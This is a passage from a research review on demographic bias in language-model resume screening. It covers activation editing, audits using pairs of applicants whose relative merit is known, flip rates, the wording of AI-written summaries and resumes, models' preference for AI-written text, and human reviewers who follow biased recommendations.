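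In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether reducing one bias affects others. They applied four methods to ten models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Two of the methods deleted a direction for race, gender, religion or profession from the model's internal representations. The researchers then measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. Deletion at one layer reduced this rate for the targeted bias in only 35% of runs, and deletion at five layers did so in 42.5%. Across all four methods, a combined score for fairness and coherence got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks on untargeted biases.

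These results are a reason to test for side effects, but they are not strong evidence against midpoint editing. Chand and colleagues calculated each direction from the final layer, using pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is". In the one-layer version, they deleted it at the second-to-last layer. They also counted any fall in the stereotype share as a success, even though the ideal share is 50% and a model can fall below that. Nobody appears to have run the same broad check on the resume edit, which changes the model's representations of race and gender and might affect how it treats age, religion or disability.

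Disability is a particular concern because models seem to penalize disabled candidates while favoring women and Black candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Removing the race and gender preferences would leave the disability penalty in place. An employer could also edit a direction for disability, but a single direction can't represent several disabilities or racial groups. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups, Black and White, and two genders, men and women.

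### A hidden direction in mortgage decisions

Work published in 2026 studied demographic directions in new tasks but did not repeat the resume edit. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for a race direction in a model whose decisions seemed fair. They gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except for the name, to Gemma-3 12B. The model approved 27.3% of applications with White-associated names and 27.1% of those with Black-associated names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. Yet the average activations for the two groups grew steadily further apart through most of the model's 48 layers.

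The researchers then added the difference to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. In the middle layers, adding 40 times the average difference turned nearly all the approvals into rejections. Shifting the activations for applicants with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had little effect. In Qwen2.5 14B the asymmetry reversed, and in Llama 3.1 8B the additions produced no reliable changes.

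An edit 40 times larger than the natural difference may simply disrupt the model. To rule this out, Tripathy and Buckmann added differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But those differences were also much smaller, so the control edits were weaker. A fairer control would scale them to the same size. The experiment shows that large edits along these directions can change the model's decisions, but it doesn't show that the directions affect decisions in ordinary use.

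Pushing Gemma-3 12B towards the Black-associated side led to mortgage rejections, whereas the same model favoured Black applicants for jobs at Meta. An employer who tried to correct bias by adding a direction would therefore have to know which way the bias ran in each task. Moving everyone to the midpoint seems to have an advantage here because it doesn't require this knowledge. But if a model reacts more strongly to movement in one direction than the other, the midpoint method may change the overall acceptance rate. This might help explain the large shift in Gemma-3 12B's hiring decisions.

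### Dialect

Karvonen and Marks did not test dialect, and a race direction learned from names may not affect how a model reacts to habitual *be*. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a separate dialect direction, the average difference in activations between 7,000 tweets in African American English and their standard English translations. The researchers added this direction at four layers of six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

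Researchers added a dialect direction to models' activations so that the models would continue African American English texts without switching to standard English. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, which suggests that models represent dialect in a form that researchers can edit. But a resume screener should give both dialects the same score, and pushing activations further towards one dialect wouldn't achieve that. The natural next step is to move activations to the midpoint along the dialect direction and compare scores for paired application answers. Measuring the angle between the dialect and race directions would also indicate early on, with little computation, whether one edit could cover both.

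### When groups differ in qualifications

A direction can also capture job qualifications if they are unevenly distributed in the source texts. If an employer calculates a gender direction from its own records, and more men than women in them have engineering degrees, the difference between the average representations of men and women partly represents the degree. Removing that difference makes the model worse at recognising engineers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear edits of this kind cannot avoid this conflict. In this example, no such edit could make the averages for men and women equal both overall and among applicants with the same degree status, and still leave a linear classifier able to tell who has the degree.

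One demonstration of the problem used chest X-rays, in which the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE removed the overall difference between patients with and without tubes, a classifier could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. A modified version that removed the difference within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost diagnostic accuracy. For hiring, the simplest precaution is to calculate directions from matched texts that differ only in the marker, so that qualifications don't affect them. No experiment described here measured whether an edited model still gives a skill such as fluent Mandarin its proper weight.

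### Who can use the method

Editing requires access to the model's activations while it runs. An employer has this access when it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but not when it sends resumes to Claude, Gemini or GPT through an ordinary interface, so Karvonen and Marks could test the edit only on open models. The companies that run commercial models could apply the edit themselves, and their customers could check the result with a name-swap audit, which doesn't require access to the activations.

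An employer with its own model can add the edit with little extra computation, since it takes only a projection and a subtraction per direction at every layer. But the directions are specific to one set of weights, so a new version of the model needs new directions and a new audit. That audit should include full job descriptions, which the resume experiment lacked, and the employer's actual document formats, because the edit by Nguyen and Tan worked so badly on a bulleted list.

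## Tests against applicants whose relative merit is known

A screener that tosses a coin for every applicant will, over many applications, show no callback gap between groups and pass the four-fifths rule, but it is useless because it ignores merit. So if a prompt, a redaction tool or an edit to a model's activations closes the gap between two groups, it may have removed a bias or merely made the decisions more random. To tell which, a researcher needs to test the screener on pairs of applicants whose relative merit is known.

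Employers' records don't supply pairs of applicants whose relative merit is known. They show whom recruiters chose, which may reflect the recruiters' prejudices, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. Castleman and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing their own applicants.

### Building the pairs

The researchers collected 186 adverts for 25 kinds of job from Greenhouse, a recruitment platform. For each advert, they:

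1. had a model list the required and preferred qualifications;
2. had Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 write a base resume that met every requirement and offered nothing more;
3. removed one to three required qualifications to create a weaker applicant, or added one to three preferred ones to create a stronger applicant;
4. reworded the base resume to create equally qualified applicants, and added names or other signals of race and sex.

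Two axioms then determine the right answer. Call the job-relevant attributes of an applicant *a* the set *R*(*a*).

- Strict preference: if *R*(*a*) contains everything in *R*(*b*) and something more, a valid screener prefers *a*.
- Indifference: if *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*) are the same, a valid screener treats the two as equal, whatever else differs.

Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the screener picks the better applicant, and discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains.

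A coin toss scores 0.5 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A screener that always abstains scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so neither measure is much use alone.

The axioms don't determine which applicant is better when each has something the other lacks, such as when one knows SQL and the other has management experience. A screener that fails the test is unreliable, but one that passes may still make poor decisions, because many real choices are of this kind.

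### Results for nine models

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, picking the better applicant in about 96% of pairs overall. When only one qualification differed, GPT-4o-mini and the two Llama models did so in 44% to 67% of pairs. The table's first column of figures covers all the jobs and gives the results for resumes from each of the two models that wrote them. The other columns cover software engineers, with unequal pairs that differ by one to three qualifications.

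| Model | Better applicant picked, one difference | Better picked | Abstained | Worse picked | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97% | 3% | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 94% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 94% | 6% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74%, 82% | 96% | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73%, 84% | 89% | 9% | 2% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66%, 73% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
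| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, 67% | 74% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50%, 59% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 72% | 26% | 2% | 96% |

Most errors were refusals to choose, which made up 93% of errors for the median model. Criterion validity counts a refusal and a wrong choice as equally bad, which hides a large difference between the two Llama models. Their scores for software engineers are almost the same, but the smaller model picked the worse applicant about seven times as often. An employer with a recruiter to settle ties would much prefer the larger model.

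Some of the differences in the table reflect how readily a model declares a tie rather than how well it judges resumes. When the researchers rephrased the instructions by hand, Gemma's discriminant validity rose from 37% to 89% and its criterion validity fell from 96% to 69%. The scores of most other models changed much less.

A few of the errors are also debatable. In one pair, the stronger applicant's only advantage was a sentence about technical curiosity and passion, and six of the nine models abstained. In another, one applicant had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, but the advert accepted equivalent experience. Seven of eight models abstained, as a sensible recruiter might.

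Castleman and colleagues also took real resumes from a Reddit forum, then added and removed qualifications as before. For software engineers, criterion validity fell by 9 percentage points on average, entirely because the models abstained more often.

*Can AI Judge You?* applies the same method to four newer open models, with 210 resumes for 14 jobs in India. MiniMax-M3's average score for one software job fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the resume lost three required qualifications, yet the model shortlisted every version. A yes-or-no answer can therefore miss differences that appear in the scores. In side-by-side comparisons, all four models picked the stronger resume more often when it was presented second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it was presented first. The paper concludes that the weaker resume was more likely to win in that order, but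 this doesn't follow, because the models could also declare a tie.

### Does over-correction override merit?

Castleman and colleagues also counted how often models chose an applicant from each group over an equally qualified one. When only names signalled race and sex, the rate was 0.10 for White men and 0.11 to 0.12 for the other groups. When awards and associations signalled them explicitly, it was 0.14 for White men and an average of 0.24 for the others. Models could abstain in both tests. When they had to choose, they picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups. For a German-speaking sales job, the differences shrank or reversed.

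This agrees with the shift away from favouring White-associated names that Gao and colleagues found. Castleman and colleagues suggest that post-training meant to reduce bias may now cause demographic signals to override qualifications. A less worrying explanation is that the models assess merit correctly and have a slight demographic bias that matters only when two applicants are otherwise equal.

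Equal pairs can't show which of these explanations is right, because they contain no difference in merit to override. The explicit signals were also poorly matched. A Black man might be president of the "Black Men in Computer Science Association", while a White man might chair the "European Computer Science Society", a name that doesn't indicate sex and only weakly indicates race. Another White man had an award from a "European Men's Professional Association", which a model might treat as odd. The differences were much smaller when names were the signal, which suggests that some of the gap came from the organisations themselves.

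A better test is whether weaker applicants from some groups beat stronger applicants from others. Castleman and colleagues tested such pairs, using names to signal group, and report that models "over-assessed" the weaker applicant in 39% of cases for White men and 46% for Black women. But they counted abstentions as over-assessments, so the figures don't show how often the weaker applicant won. The rates are also far above the error rate of about 16% implied by their main results, and they don't explain why.

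Stronger evidence that the preference can outweigh merit comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They gave each of 29 models 70,800 pairs of applicants who differed in qualifications, stated each applicant's race, sex and disability status outright, and required a choice. They then estimated

log(odds of picking *a* over *b*) = β × difference in group + δ × difference in qualifications

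For instruction-tuned models, β was 0.119 for women, so a woman would beat an otherwise identical man about 53% of the time. With roughly one more year of education, the man would have an equal chance. For Black applicants, β was 0.079, equivalent to about eight months of education. These preferences can therefore outweigh only a small difference in merit.

Post-training increased the models' preference for women about fivefold. The models had barely responded to qualifications beforehand, and post-training also multiplied the weights on those by roughly 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the preference for women therefore grew by only about 10% to 50%, which makes the fivefold increase weaker evidence that bias training overrides merit than it first appears. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training as a whole, so they can't tell how much of the change came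 from the parts intended to reduce bias.

Other experiments support the tie-breaking explanation. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between two resumes from the same profession, then swapped the male and female names and asked again. The models favoured the resumes with female names. Rozado (2026) notes that this preference was not apparent when models rated the resumes individually. In Chen and Xiao's Sydney experiment, an apparently severe disparity disappeared once the models could declare ties.

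*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with ties allowed. The models tied every set of identical applications, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The study also mixed applications of four quality levels, giving each race an equal share of every level. In an extended hiring test, Black applicants' average rank differed from White applicants' by less than 0.01 positions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.044 positions worse to 0.060 better. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions.

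But allowing ties does not always remove the preference. In the tests by Castleman and colleagues for nurse practitioner jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the Black applicant in 37% of equal pairs and the White applicant in 14%, even though it could abstain. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 98%. (The published race results for software engineers repeat the results for sex figure for figure, evidently by mistake.)

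On balance, the evidence supports a modest group preference that can decide close cases, especially when a resume states the applicant's group plainly. It doesn't support the claim that recent models generally put group before merit. Wang and colleagues used explicit labels, forced choices and mostly older models, while Vohra and Ravikiran used names, ties and newer models, and any of these could explain why their results differ. One could test this by varying the merit gap from zero to three qualifications, with and without ties allowed, and measuring the gap at which the preference stops changing the winner.

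Even a preference that affects only close cases can matter to an employer. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that researchers disagree on whether to call it a bias or a corrective, but say it could create legal risk in either direction.

### Abstention and random tie-breaking

An employer can let the screener abstain and have a recruiter decide the close cases. This takes recruiter time, and how much depends heavily on the model. On the real software resumes, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in 8% of unequal pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 57%. Abstention also leaves any remaining choice between groups to the recruiter, who may have a preference too.

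When a model declares ties, it can be unclear which applicants belong in the tied group at the top of a ranking. Suppose applicant A has one more qualification than B, who has one more than C. A model that doesn't detect differences of one qualification ties A with B and B with C, but ranks A above C. The employer must then decide where the tied group ends, which determines B's place.

The employer can test for a tie instead of relying on the model to recognise one. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes a method for conventional classifiers that trains many versions on resampled data and abstains when too few of them agree. The equivalent for a language model would be to repeat the comparison and accept only a consistent winner. Repetition alone wouldn't catch a consistent preference for women, so the employer should also swap the names and the order of the resumes. This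 gives four combinations, which take four calls instead of one, and the result counts as a tie unless the same applicant wins all four.

When there are too few interviews for everyone, the employer can settle ties by lottery. Ordinary software should draw the winner, since a model asked to pick at random may favour certain names or places in the list. A lottery among truly equal applicants does not lower the expected quality of those chosen. But models sometimes declare a tie between unequal applicants. With the software engineering figures above, a coin toss after every abstention would leave Llama 3.3 70B choosing the worse applicant in about 15% of unequal pairs (the original 2% plus half of the 26% on which it abstained), and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 2%.

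*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that lotteries are also fairer when several employers use the same screener. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to ten employers, each with ten interviews to offer. If all ten employers use the same ranking, they interview the same ten people and the other 90 get no interviews. If each employer holds an independent lottery, each person has a 0.9¹⁰ chance of getting no interviews, so about 35 people get none.

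Jain and colleagues go further and defend lotteries among applicants who aren't equal, with better chances for stronger candidates. In one version, each person's chance is

*wᵢ* = *cᵢ* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*)

where *cᵢ* is the strength of that person's claim to the job. Their reasons are that a slightly weaker claim still deserves some chance and that the scores are uncertain anyway. However, with claims of 0.9 and 0.6, the weaker applicant would win 40% of the time. Few employers would accept that if they trusted the scores. A lottery restricted to applicants whom the screener can't reliably separate is easier to defend.

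### The same evidence in a different form

A screener can also fail to recognise an applicant's merit when only the resume's presentation changes. Chen and Xiao tested this in a separate experiment with six small open models. They used a US government database to describe 17 occupations and created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified applicants for each. Each applicant had an ordinary bulleted resume and four altered versions of it. One added redundant wording, one turned the bullet points into paragraphs, one had more polished prose, and one imitated the errors that software makes when extracting text from a document. Automated checks rejected versions that lost facts or added skills.

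The models scored each resume separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two applicants at a time. A *flip* occurred when the result changed after both resumes took on the same altered form:

flip rate = comparisons whose result changed / all comparisons between original and altered versions

With each model's best prompt format, flip rates ranged from 28.5% for Llama-3.2-3B to 45.6% for Gemma-2-2B. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at ranking stronger applicants above weaker ones (78.1%) but still flipped 29.6% of its decisions. For Qwen2.5-7B, extraction errors caused the most flips (47.2%) and redundant wording the fewest (25.2%).

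A flip can correct an earlier mistake, and a change from a tie to a narrow win also counts as a flip, so these figures don't mean that the wrong applicant won in a third of cases. One in five of the original comparisons was between applicants of the same level, where a tiny change in score is enough to flip the decision. Two older programs that match words flipped only 4% to 5% of decisions, but they ranked the stronger applicant higher less than half the time, so a low flip rate doesn't show that a program judges merit well. The language models tested were far smaller than the best current ones, which may flip fewer decisions.

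### When instability looks like group bias

An unstable screener can appear biased in a small audit. If it gives the two resumes different decisions in 30% of name-swapped pairs but favors neither group on average, more than a third of 50-pair audits would still show a callback gap of at least 8 percentage points in either direction.

Counting changed decisions instead of measuring the gap makes the problem worse. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on medical AI, recommends comparing how often a model's answer changes after a demographic change with how often it changes when the same prompt is repeated. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that this background rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models in clinical tasks.

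Suppose a model says yes to a resume with probability *p* under one name and *q* under another. Then

flip rate between names = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

background rate = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

The difference between the two is (*p* − *q*)². If *p* is 60% and *q* is 50%, the name makes a difference of 10 points, but the flip rate rises only from 49% to 50%. Almost all the flips would have happened anyway. A test of direction, such as McNemar's, is much more likely to detect the bias.

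Individual cases can mislead in the same way. *Can AI Judge You?* reports no significant average effect of Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes, but GPT-OSS-120B scored one version of a resume 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, which lacks that association. Other examples favoured the protected group. With 80 names on each resume, a search for the largest differences will find pairs like these even if the scores vary at random.

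An auditor also cannot rely on another model to judge whether the decisions are biased. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos and informal spelling made model judges more likely to flag neutral text as biased than to miss actual bias.

Instability becomes group bias when presentation differs between groups. Suppose a screener advances 30% of applicants with a clean layout but only 20% of equally qualified applicants whose layout confuses it. If 20% of one group and 40% of another use the confusing layout, it advances 28% of the first group and 26% of the second. A name-swap audit would miss this two-point gap, which is about the size of the racial gap in callbacks that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. Hedging and dialect could have a similar effect if a screener marks them down.

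Chen and Xiao didn't test whether presentation differs between groups. They also changed both resumes in each comparison in the same way, but in practice polished resumes compete against plain ones. A more realistic test would change only one resume and record whether that applicant gains or loses. An employer can reduce the risk by extracting the facts from every resume into one standard form before scoring, and checking that the extraction works equally well for every layout.

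## Experiments on summaries, AI-written resumes and human reviewers

Most of the experiments so far changed a resume and measured the effect on its score. In practice, a chatbot may have written the resume, and a recruiter may rely on a model's summary or recommendations to decide whom to interview. Bias can enter at each of these steps, even if the scoring treats everyone alike.

### Names and the wording of summaries

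In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's name changes what a model writes about them. They started with 1,073 fictitious resumes, which combined realistic career histories with task descriptions from a US government database of occupations. They matched the resumes with real job adverts and made eight versions of each, with names that suggested a Black, White, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Four models summarised every version twice, producing 982,656 summaries.

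Each summary had four sentences. The first three could report only facts from the resume, while the fourth explained how the applicant's experience suited the job. The prompt required neutral references such as "they", and 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name.

The name had almost no effect on the factual sentences or on how positive the summary sounded. Average length differed by less than one word between groups. The groups differed in the fourth sentence, which the researchers used software to rate from 0 to 1 for subjectivity and for *agency*, how far the text presents someone as acting on their own initiative.

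In one case, Llama-3.1-8B assessed the same resume for a chief executive's job under two names. With an Asian woman's name, the model's sentence mentioned "the ability to direct staff" and got an agency score of 0.08. With a Black man's name, it mentioned "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" and got 0.90. Many recruiters would hardly notice the difference between these phrases, so a large gap in agency scores may make little difference to a recruiter's impression.

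A model can also write two different summaries of the same resume under the same name. To allow for this, the researchers set a threshold that only 5% of the differences between such repeats exceeded, then counted how often changing the name produced a larger difference. GPT-4o-mini's summaries differed by more than the threshold about as often when the name changed as when it stayed the same. The three open models' summaries did so more often when the name changed, and many of the most affected pairs included a Hispanic- or Asian-associated name.

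Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the demographic contrast between names causes these large differences. They cite two findings: name length made no difference, and pairs of names from the same racial group were less likely to produce a large change. But the man and woman in each racial group shared a surname, so those pairs differed only in the first name, while pairs from different groups differed in both names. Changing more of the text might cause more large differences regardless of what the names suggest. A control using same-group pairs that differ in both first name and surname would separate these explanations.

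### From a summary to a decision

The researchers then had two models score applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10, using 5,000 sets of eight versions. The models read the resume, the evaluative sentence alone or the whole summary. Suppose that an employer advances everyone who scores at least 6, and that *k* of the eight versions do so. The share of name pairs with different outcomes is then

flip rate = *k*(8 − *k*) / 28

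because eight names form 28 pairs. The results below are for summaries written by Gemma, whose evaluative sentences varied most.

| Model scoring the applicant | Text it read | Sets with scores at least 2 points apart | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Resume | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Resume | 8.1% | 2.9% |
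| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the models read resumes, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the evaluative sentence, it showed no significant differences between groups, but its decisions changed more often when the name changed. An audit that compared only group averages would therefore have counted the evaluative sentence as an improvement. Redaction alone would achieve part of that improvement, since the second model can't react to a name that the summary leaves out.

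The flip rate is also an average, so it can hide differences between applicants. If four of an applicant's eight versions advance, 57% of the name pairs have different outcomes. Gemma's average flip rate of 10.2% could therefore come from about 18% of applicants with this even split, while the name makes no difference for the other 82%.

Employers are more likely to show recruiters the whole summary than one sentence of it. Decisions based on the whole summary were about as stable as those based on the resume, slightly more so for GPT-4o-mini and slightly less so for Gemma. The facts in the summary seem to limit the influence of its evaluation, but not always. Among the tenth of sets whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency, 15.2% had scores at least 2 points apart with the whole summary, compared with 7.2% with the resume.

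In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large difference, repeating the summary under the same name did too. An employer could therefore summarise each resume twice and send the applicant to a recruiter if the two evaluations differ substantially. This check requires no information about anyone's race or sex, but it would miss roughly a quarter of the cases. A simpler precaution is to leave out the evaluative sentence and show recruiters only the facts. The experiment did not test how human recruiters respond to either kind of summary.

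### Gender in AI-written resumes

A chatbot can introduce bias while writing an applicant's resume, before the employer sees it. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 resumes for 54 occupations, using typical male and female names (Stanford University, 2025). ChatGPT gave women work histories that made them look younger and less experienced. When it then evaluated the resumes, it rated older men more highly.

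In that experiment the model invented the work histories, whereas a real applicant would supply their own and correct any wrong dates. A chatbot could still emphasise different parts of the same career. An applicant who checks only for errors might not notice that the draft mentions organising meetings but leaves out managing the budget.

A more detailed experiment appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers used six language models to generate 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations, with a gender assigned at random in the prompts. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy, so redaction would leave many clues to gender in such resumes.

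The researchers also separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the later evaluation. The logic is easiest to see with a formula. Let *s*(*w*, *g*) be the average score of resumes that a model wrote for gender *w* and that the screener reads with a name of gender *g*. With F for women and M for men,

total gap = *s*(F, F) − *s*(M, M) = [*s*(F, F) − *s*(M, F)] + [*s*(M, F) − *s*(M, M)]

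In the first bracket, the wording changes but the name's gender stays the same. In the second, only the name changes, as in a name-swap audit. Such an audit can therefore measure the second bracket accurately and still miss everything in the first.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

Across all 98 occupations in the *PNAS* experiment, the average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero. But women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones. The results also varied between models, and stating gender explicitly did not always have the same effect as indicating it with a name.

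Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School gives the size of these effects in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the experiment. Scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. Recommended salaries differed by 1.6% on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, far less than the actual pay gap between men and women.

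Carrasco Farré suggests that opposite gaps explain why earlier audits contradicted each other. This is plausible for audits that covered different kinds of work. *JobFair*, for example, found the strongest bias against men in healthcare, where most workers are women. The explanation is less convincing for GPT-3.5, which one team found favoured men and another found favoured women, because both teams used entry-level jobs.

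He also recommends auditing each occupation separately, which requires many more resumes than an overall audit. The *PNAS* experiment produced 360 resumes per occupation, or about 180 for each gender. If half of them passed and the screener ignored gender, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5 points in about a third of occupations. Grouping occupations by their share of women reduces this problem. An employer that fills only a few kinds of job can focus its test on those, using pairs of resumes that differ only in the name.

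Carrasco Farré reports that telling the models to be neutral made almost no difference, while telling them to favour women changed scores by more than 20%. That change is over seven times the gap in the most segregated occupations, so an employer who told a model to favour women to correct a small disadvantage would give them a much larger advantage.

### Models' preference for AI-written text

The choice of writing tool can also affect an applicant's chances, regardless of gender or race. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 resumes that people had written before chatbots became common. They had models write a new professional summary for the top of each resume, based on the rest of the text. A model then compared its own summary with the human one, without seeing the rest of the resume or a job advert, and picked the stronger.

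The paper defines self-preference as the share of pairs in which the model picked its own text minus the share in which it picked the other text. After adjusting for measures of writing quality, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models. Since the model had to choose one summary in every pair, a self-preference of 82% means it picked its own summary in 91% of pairs and the human one in 9%.

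They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool had five applicants, each with a human-written and a model-written version of their resume, and the model shortlisted four of the ten resumes. The model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The differences were largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

"Self-preference" may be a misleading name for much of this effect. The effect was much weaker and less consistent when the alternative came from another model instead of a person. Before any adjustment for quality, GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summary over its own in about 70% of pairs. An applicant may therefore gain most of the advantage by using any capable model, even if the employer uses a different one.

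A bias towards AI-written text is also difficult to separate from a reasonable preference for clearer writing. Xu and colleagues had people judge a sample of the summaries, and the models tended to pick their own even when the judges preferred the human-written one. But each comparison had only three judges, who rated 30 pairs each. The advantage of AI text was smaller when the models only revised what the applicant had written, although for some models it still exceeded 90% on at least one measure.

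The researchers tested two remedies. The first instructed the model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text. The second took a majority vote among the main model and two very small models that had shown little preference for their own writing. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the self-preference that would remain if the two small models voted by coin toss. They would then outvote the main model a quarter of the time, which would halve the self-preference.

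| Main model | Before | With the instruction | With the majority vote | With two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

Voting looks like the better remedy for self-preference, but coin tosses would have achieved most of the same reduction. The published results for the remedies measure only self-preference, so they don't show whether voting also made the screener worse at recognising a stronger summary. The instruction is cheaper and less likely to add random errors, but its effect varied widely between models.

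### Cover letters and complete applications

Screeners normally have more to read than a short summary. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on cover letters, with and without the applicant's CV. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models also scored the applications from 1 to 10.

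When the screeners saw only the letter, its average score ranged from 0.53 points below a screener's usual level to 0.45 above it, depending on which model wrote it. With the CV included, the most favoured writer's advantage fell to 0.12 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the largest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. Xu and colleagues found much larger effects, probably in part because their models were forced to choose and had little to read, though Pagan and colleagues did not test letters written by people.

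Small differences can still change a shortlist. The researchers took the 25 candidates whom each screener ranked highest on their CVs alone and gave them letters written by the small Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the other 25 candidates letters written by DeepSeek V3.2. On average, this pushed 1.8 more of the stronger candidates out of the top 25 than when everyone used the Llama model, the worst result of any combination. Even when every candidate used the same model, adding letters displaced about two of the stronger 25.

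The screeners rewarded letters that closely matched the job advert and were easy to read. The researchers measured about twenty features of the writing, including these two, length, vocabulary and tone. Together, the features accounted for the scores almost as well as the writer's identity did, which suggests that the screeners were reacting to style rather than recognising a particular model's work. Pagan and colleagues worry about applicants who can't pay for a good model and run a small one on their own computer. Many such applicants would probably use the free version of a commercial chatbot, so the effect on poorer applicants remains uncertain, though writing tools could still become a proxy for income.

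### Reviewers who follow the model

Employers often rely on a person to catch a screener's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. To find out how well review works, they recruited 575 people online and analysed 1,526 decisions by the 528 who provided usable data.

For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers excluded decisions to interview this person, so every remaining choice had a majority from one group. All the applicants had men's names, and the resumes also signalled race through clubs and associations.

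The model's recommendations were simulated. In the moderate condition, they favoured either White applicants or the other group about as often as three embedding rankers had favoured White applicants in a test with the same kinds of resume. In the severe condition, they included both applicants from one group and none from the other. The table compares how often the recommendations favoured White applicants with the estimated probability that participants chose a White majority.

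| Recommendations | High-status jobs: model | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: model | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
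| Only the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. The 90% figure is the share of selections with a White majority, not the share of selected applicants who were White. Participants chose three of four applicants, two from each group, so a White majority meant two White applicants and one from the other group. At 90%, White applicants were selected about 95% of the time and the other group about 55%. With moderate bias in high-status jobs, the rates were 87.5% and 62.5%, a ratio of 0.71, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

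These results are good evidence that reviewers don't automatically correct a biased screener, but the task made it easy to follow the model. Since the four suitable applicants were about equal, reviewers could accept a recommendation without choosing a weaker applicant. The experiment therefore can't show how often they would accept a weaker applicant because the model recommended them. Wilson and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on AI when the task was easy. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience did not clearly affect how closely they followed the model.

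### Measures to make review more independent

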